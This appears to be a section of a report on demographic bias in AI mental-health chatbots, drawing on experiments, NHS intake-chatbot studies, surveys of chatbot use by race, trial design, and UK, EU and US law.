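Many services will have a clinician make the final decision after seeing a model's suggestion, so the biases of the two can combine. If the clinician adopts the suggestion in a share w of cases and otherwise decides alone, then

final gap = (1 − w) × clinician's gap + w × model's gap

If clinicians have no racial gap, the model has a gap of 20 percentage points, and clinicians adopt its suggestion 40 per cent of the time, the final gap is 8 points. If clinicians instead start with a gap of 15 points and the model's is 5, the same adoption rate reduces the final gap to 11 points.

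The formula assumes that clinicians are equally likely to follow the model whoever the client is. The final gap will be larger than the formula predicts if clinicians more readily accept suggestions that fit stereotypes they hold, and smaller if they reject suggestions that seem stereotyped.

In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) asked 438 clinicians and 516 non-clinicians to read descriptions of mental health emergencies and decide whether to send medical help or the police. Without advice, neither group's decisions depended on the race or religion of the man in crisis. When a deliberately biased model recommended what to do, both groups chose to send the police more often for African American and Muslim men.

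The form of the advice made a large difference. When the same kind of biased model only flagged a risk of violence, without recommending an action, participants' decisions remained unbiased. People have to decide for themselves what a flagged risk means, whereas they can just accept a recommendation. The emergencies were descriptions on a screen, and clinicians with a real caller might resist bad advice more firmly, or rely on it more if they were tired and had several calls waiting.

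The result matters for any intake system that presents a likely diagnosis or risk level. A service could have clinicians record their own judgement before they see the model's, then track how often they change their minds and for which clients. It could also compare the gaps between demographic groups before and after clinicians see the model's judgement, to find out whether the model makes clinicians more or less fair.

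## Evidence from services in use and from their users

The largest body of evidence from working services comes from Limbic Access, the intake chatbot on the websites of several NHS Talking Therapies services. The evidence covers who asks for help and how quickly they get it. People still do the counselling, so the results cannot show whether a chatbot would counsel every group equally well.

### An intake chatbot in England

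*Using Conversational AI to Facilitate Mental Health Assessments and Improve Clinical Efficiency* compared 21,568 people referred by a chatbot with 43,294 who came by phone, web form, GP or another route. The data came from nine services between November 2021 and August 2022. Those who used the chatbot waited less, dropped out less often and recovered more often. But people chose their own route, and the researchers had no demographic information about those who didn't use the chatbot, so they could not tell whether it narrowed or widened the gaps between groups.

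They did have these details for the chatbot's users. They adjusted for age, gender, ethnicity and disability when they compared the 97 per cent who answered extra clinical questions with the 3 per cent who skipped them. The adjustment makes the comparison fairer, but it doesn't show whether recovery rates differed by ethnicity.

Some of the benefits may have had little to do with AI. Chatbot users could book an assessment directly in the service's calendar, which an ordinary web form could also offer. The service also used their questionnaire scores to set the assessment's length. This saves clinicians' time, but if people in one group tend to understate their symptoms on questionnaires, they could get a short appointment for a serious problem.

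In 2024, Johanna Habicht and colleagues, several of whom worked for the chatbot's maker, published a larger study in *Nature Medicine*. It covered 129,400 people and compared referrals to services that had adopted the chatbot with referrals to services that had not. Referrals rose by 6 per cent in services without the chatbot and by 15 per cent in services with it, where they rose by 29 per cent among people from ethnic minorities and by 179 per cent among non-binary people.

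These percentages can make the change in who uses a service look bigger than it was. If 20 of every 100 referrals came from ethnic minorities before the chatbot arrived, the reported increases would make that about 26 of every 115 afterwards, raising their share from 20 to 22 per cent. Non-binary people are a very small share of referrals, so even a near tripling adds few clients.

To find out why people liked the chatbot, the researchers used software to sort written feedback from 42,332 users. The feedback suggested two possible reasons for the wider access: users did not have to deal with a person, and the conversation helped them realise that they needed treatment. Both are plausible, but people who gave up halfway or never opened the chatbot are unlikely to have left feedback.

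The services were not randomly assigned to use the chatbot, so those that bought it may also have been trying to reach minorities in other ways. Better records could also explain part of the increase, because a chatbot that asks everybody about their gender may identify non-binary clients whom a GP's referral letter would have described as men or women.

Even if the chatbot caused the whole increase, a referral does not guarantee treatment. Most ethnic minority groups in South London were less likely than White British people to be assessed after referral, so a service could attract more Black clients and still lose a larger share of them than of White British clients before treatment.

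### Self-referral without a chatbot

The chatbot lets people refer themselves, and self-referral might widen access without any AI. *Improving access to psychological therapy* (Clark, Layard and colleagues, 2009) provides some evidence from its evaluation of an early experiment in Newham, an ethnically mixed part of east London. A therapy service opened there in 2006 and soon began to accept people without a GP's referral, which was unusual in the NHS.

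Black people made up 22.2 per cent of the 203 self-referrals and 15.9 per cent of the 688 GP referrals, so their share was about 40 per cent higher among self-referrals. The difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.041), and the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about 13 percentage points.

Self-referral also reached people with problems that GPs seldom referred. Social phobia was the main diagnosis for 13 per cent of self-referrers and 3 per cent of people whom GPs referred. The figures for obsessive-compulsive disorder were 8 and 3 per cent. Someone who is afraid of talking to strangers has a reason to avoid talking to a doctor, and might like a chatbot for the same reason.

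Self-referral alone is unlikely to explain Habicht and colleagues' results, because Talking Therapies services already allowed it before they introduced the chatbot. Self-referral also doesn't always help the same groups. In South London, Black African and Asian people were less likely than White British people to refer themselves. The effect probably depends on how a service advertises self-referral and how easy it is to use.

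A good web form might still do as well as the chatbot. A service could test this by randomly showing its website visitors either the chatbot or a short form with the same questions and booking calendar, then comparing who finishes.

Newham also has early results by ethnicity. Among people who had at least two sessions and were unwell at the start, 50 per cent of White clients, 54 per cent of Black clients and 66 per cent of Asian clients recovered. Clark and colleagues conclude that the groups were equally likely to benefit. But only about 30 Black clients had finished treatment, so the difference between Black and White recovery rates has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. Outcomes by referral route are even less certain, because only 21 self-referrers had finished.

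### Who turns to chatbots for support

Far more people talk to general chatbots than to intake tools. *Racial and ethnic differences in how adults use and view AI* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults from February 2026. The last column of the table is the second figure divided by the first.

| Group | Use chatbots | Use them for emotional support or advice | Share of chatbot users who seek support |
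|---|---|---|---|
| White | 46% | 7% | 15% |
| Hispanic | 49% | 13% | 27% |
| Black | 49% | 15% | 31% |
| Asian (English speakers) | 70% | 17% | 24% |

Black and White adults were about equally likely to use chatbots, but Black adults were twice as likely to use them for emotional support. If chatbots give Black clients worse support, the problem will affect a larger share of Black adults than overall usage figures suggest.

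A poll by the health research organisation KFF (2026) found a similar pattern with a different question. In the previous year, 21 per cent of Black adults, 19 per cent of Hispanic adults and 12 per cent of White adults had used AI for information or advice about their mental health. The figure was 30 per cent for uninsured adults and 14 per cent for insured adults. Use of AI for physical health did not differ by race or insurance, so general enthusiasm for AI is unlikely to explain these differences.

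Cost and access are more likely reasons. About a third of people with household incomes below $40,000 who had used AI for their physical or mental health gave the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason. KFF cautions that race, age and insurance overlap, since young and Hispanic adults are more likely to be uninsured. The poll therefore cannot show how much of the racial difference would remain among people with the same insurance.

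*From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports that 18 per cent of American adults use chatbots to get health information that they are uncomfortable talking about. This fits the feedback from Limbic Access users who were glad not to deal with a person.

For many users, no professional will notice if a chatbot's advice is wrong. In KFF's poll, only 42 per cent of people who had used AI for mental health later followed up with a mental health professional. But not all of the rest were using it as a counsellor. Nine per cent of all adults had talked through personal concerns with AI as they might with a companion, while other users had looked up symptoms or compared treatments.

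In a December 2026 survey by Word In Black, a network of Black news publishers, about four in ten Black adults used AI for mental health advice (Gore, 2026, *Black Adults Turn to AI for Mental Health Support, Survey Finds*). This is almost twice KFF's figure for Black adults, most likely because of how people came to take part. The St. Louis American's *AI and mental health* invited any Black adult to answer Word In Black's questions on this subject, and people who already use chatbots have more reason to respond. KFF and Pew drew most of their samples from panels of randomly selected people, so their figures are better estimates for Black Americans as a whole.

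### Who expects harm

The Word In Black survey is more useful as evidence of its respondents' concerns. Gore (2026) reports in *WIB Report* that they confide in chatbots about relationships, money and the emotional toll of racism. Many doubt that the technology understands Black people's experiences, and some fear that it is racially biased.

In *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness*, Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026) report a national survey from June 2026. The 3,488 adults surveyed were asked a broader question, whether chatbots do more to help or to hurt people who use them for support, and their answers showed a different pattern. These are the results for depression.

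| Group | More to hurt | More to help | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 39% | 14% | 34% |
| Hispanic | 31% | 22% | 32% |
| Black | 25% | 16% | 40% |
| Asian (English speakers) | 26% | 30% | 27% |

Black adults were less likely than White adults to expect harm, and more likely to be unsure. The question was about people in general, so this doesn't contradict the Word In Black findings. Someone could reasonably think that chatbots help many people with depression but understand racism poorly. Neither survey measured whether chatbots treat Black clients worse.

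Using a chatbot also doesn't prove that a person trusts it. One in five adults under 30 gets emotional support from chatbots, a larger share than in any older group, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026). Yet in the June survey, 49 per cent of adults under 30 thought that chatbots do more to hurt than help people who use them for loneliness, compared with 32 per cent of those aged 65 or over. A service could therefore be wrong to treat heavy use by a minority group as evidence that the group is well served.

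### What users found helpful or wrong

Few surveys ask users to judge the support they received and then separate the answers by group. In a 2025 survey of young Americans that did, Black respondents were less likely to describe a chatbot's mental health advice as helpful (Brown University School of Public Health, 2025). The researchers suggest that the chatbots may lack cultural competency, the ability to work well with people from different cultures.

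The survey covered 1,058 people aged 12 to 21. Only about one in eight, or roughly 140, had asked a chatbot for this kind of advice, and probably a few dozen of them at most were Black. The respondents also had different problems and used different chatbots, so the lower ratings could reflect those differences. Still, the survey records real users' judgements, which experiments with invented clients cannot do.

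Interviews can show why users give low ratings. In 2024, Zilin Ma and colleagues published interviews with 18 LGBTQ+ people and 13 others who had used chatbots based on language models for their mental health. The LGBTQ+ participants often relied on chatbots because they lacked support elsewhere, and they valued the immediate answers. But they found that the chatbots frequently missed the specifics of their situation and gave generic advice.

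This complaint is almost the reverse of distress attribution, in which a model gives a client's identity too much weight. The same model may mention a gay client's sexuality when it is irrelevant to the problem, then offer standard advice about family conflict when sexuality is the whole reason for the conflict. An instruction to mention identity less often would reduce the first mistake but could make the second more common.

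Services staffed by people also make some LGBTQ+ clients wary. For *LGBTQ+ experiences of accessing NHS adult mental health services during COVID-19*, Lowther-Payne, Caton and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people in north-west England, who described stigma, worries about disclosing their identity, and homes where they could not use remote support. The researchers recommend self-referral, among other changes. They did not ask about chatbots, and ten of the participants were White British, but the interviews suggest why a private, typed conversation might appeal to someone who can't safely be overheard.

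People who agree to an interview may have had unusually good or bad experiences, so neither set of interviews can show how common these reactions are. The interviews are more useful for finding problems that a paired test should cover. One example is generic advice, which would get a perfect score on a test for unwanted references to identity alone.

### Trials are too small to compare groups

A randomised trial can show whether a chatbot helps people get better, but its main result is an average over all participants. In 2025, researchers at Dartmouth College published a trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot built on a generative language model. About half of the 210 participants used the chatbot, while the rest were on a waiting list. Symptoms of depression fell by nearly 0.9 standard deviations more in the chatbot group, which is a large effect.

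A trial of this size could easily miss a difference between demographic groups. Suppose a fifth of the participants, 42 people, belong to a minority group, and half of them use the chatbot. That gives 21 minority participants and 84 others in each arm of the trial. If outcomes vary equally in both groups, the standard error of the gap in benefit, measured in standard deviations, is

√(2/21 + 2/84) ≈ 0.35

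If the chatbot helped the minority group only half as much as everyone else, the trial would fail to detect the difference about three times in four. An 80 per cent chance of detecting it would require more than 1,000 participants. Researchers would need fewer if they recruited equal numbers from each group. Combining several trials would also help, provided they recorded the same demographic details and published results for each group even when the differences were not significant.

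Dropout can also hide unequal treatment. If a chatbot alienates some Black clients and they leave, comparing only the clients who finish will make the chatbot look fairer than it is. Trials should therefore report both dropout and symptoms for each group.

### What developers publish

Developers of popular chatbots have data from far more conversations than any trial. In October 2024, OpenAI published a test based on real ChatGPT requests. OpenAI changed the user's name to suggest a different gender or race, then had a language model look for harmful stereotypes in the differences between replies. The model found them in about 0.1 per cent of cases.

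This is reassuring about stereotypes in ordinary use, but it is weak evidence about counselling. Most of the requests were about other things, and a reply can be colder or less useful without containing a stereotype. The model judge's ratings also matched human ratings less often on race than on gender. The test used only names, so it may not show how ChatGPT responds to dialect.

In October 2025, OpenAI also estimated that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With some 800 million weekly users at the time, that was more than a million people a week. The company reported how often its models' replies in difficult conversations met its own standards, but did not give separate rates for demographic groups.

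A developer usually doesn't know a user's race or sexuality, and guessing it from private conversations about suicide would raise serious privacy concerns. A safer method would be to ask volunteers for their demographic details and for permission to study their conversations. A developer could then publish rates of missed risk, unhelpful replies and early departures for each group.

### What the law requires

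Few laws expressly require a developer to test whether a counselling chatbot treats groups equally. Public bodies in Great Britain, including those in the NHS, come closest to having such a duty, because section 149 of the Equality Act 2010 requires them to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality of opportunity.

The Court of Appeal applied this duty to facial recognition software in 2020. It ruled that South Wales Police had not done enough to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex, even though there was no clear evidence that it was. The court held that the police were not excused by the manufacturer's decision to keep its training data secret for commercial reasons. An NHS service that buys an intake chatbot could face the same argument. The Act does not specify which tests would be enough. The duty applies to public functions, so it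 doesn't cover most commercial wellbeing apps.

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their training data for biases that could harm people's health or lead to unlawful discrimination. Many AI systems that count as medical devices are in this category, but the duty does not apply to them until August 2027 at the earliest. A general chatbot that people happen to use for emotional support is usually outside the category, and its developer mainly has to make sure users know they are talking to an AI.

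In the United States, a 2024 federal rule required healthcare providers that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts, from May 2025, to identify any tools clinicians use to make decisions about care that take race, sex, age or disability as an input. Providers also had to make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from these tools. The rule is poorly suited to language models because they can infer a client's race even if the software has no field for it. It also doesn't cover companies whose chatbots people use at home.

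American states have mostly regulated AI therapy in other ways. An Illinois law passed in August 2025 forbids anyone to offer therapy through AI without a licensed professional, and bars professionals from letting AI make therapeutic decisions or talk to clients as a therapist. A Utah law from the same year requires mental health chatbots to disclose that they are AI and limits what companies can do with users' information. Neither law requires developers to compare how their chatbots treat different groups.

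A ban on AI therapy could remove some biased products, but it would not stop people from describing their distress to a general chatbot. Uninsured people would have the most reason to do so, since they use AI for mental health the most and have the fewest alternatives.
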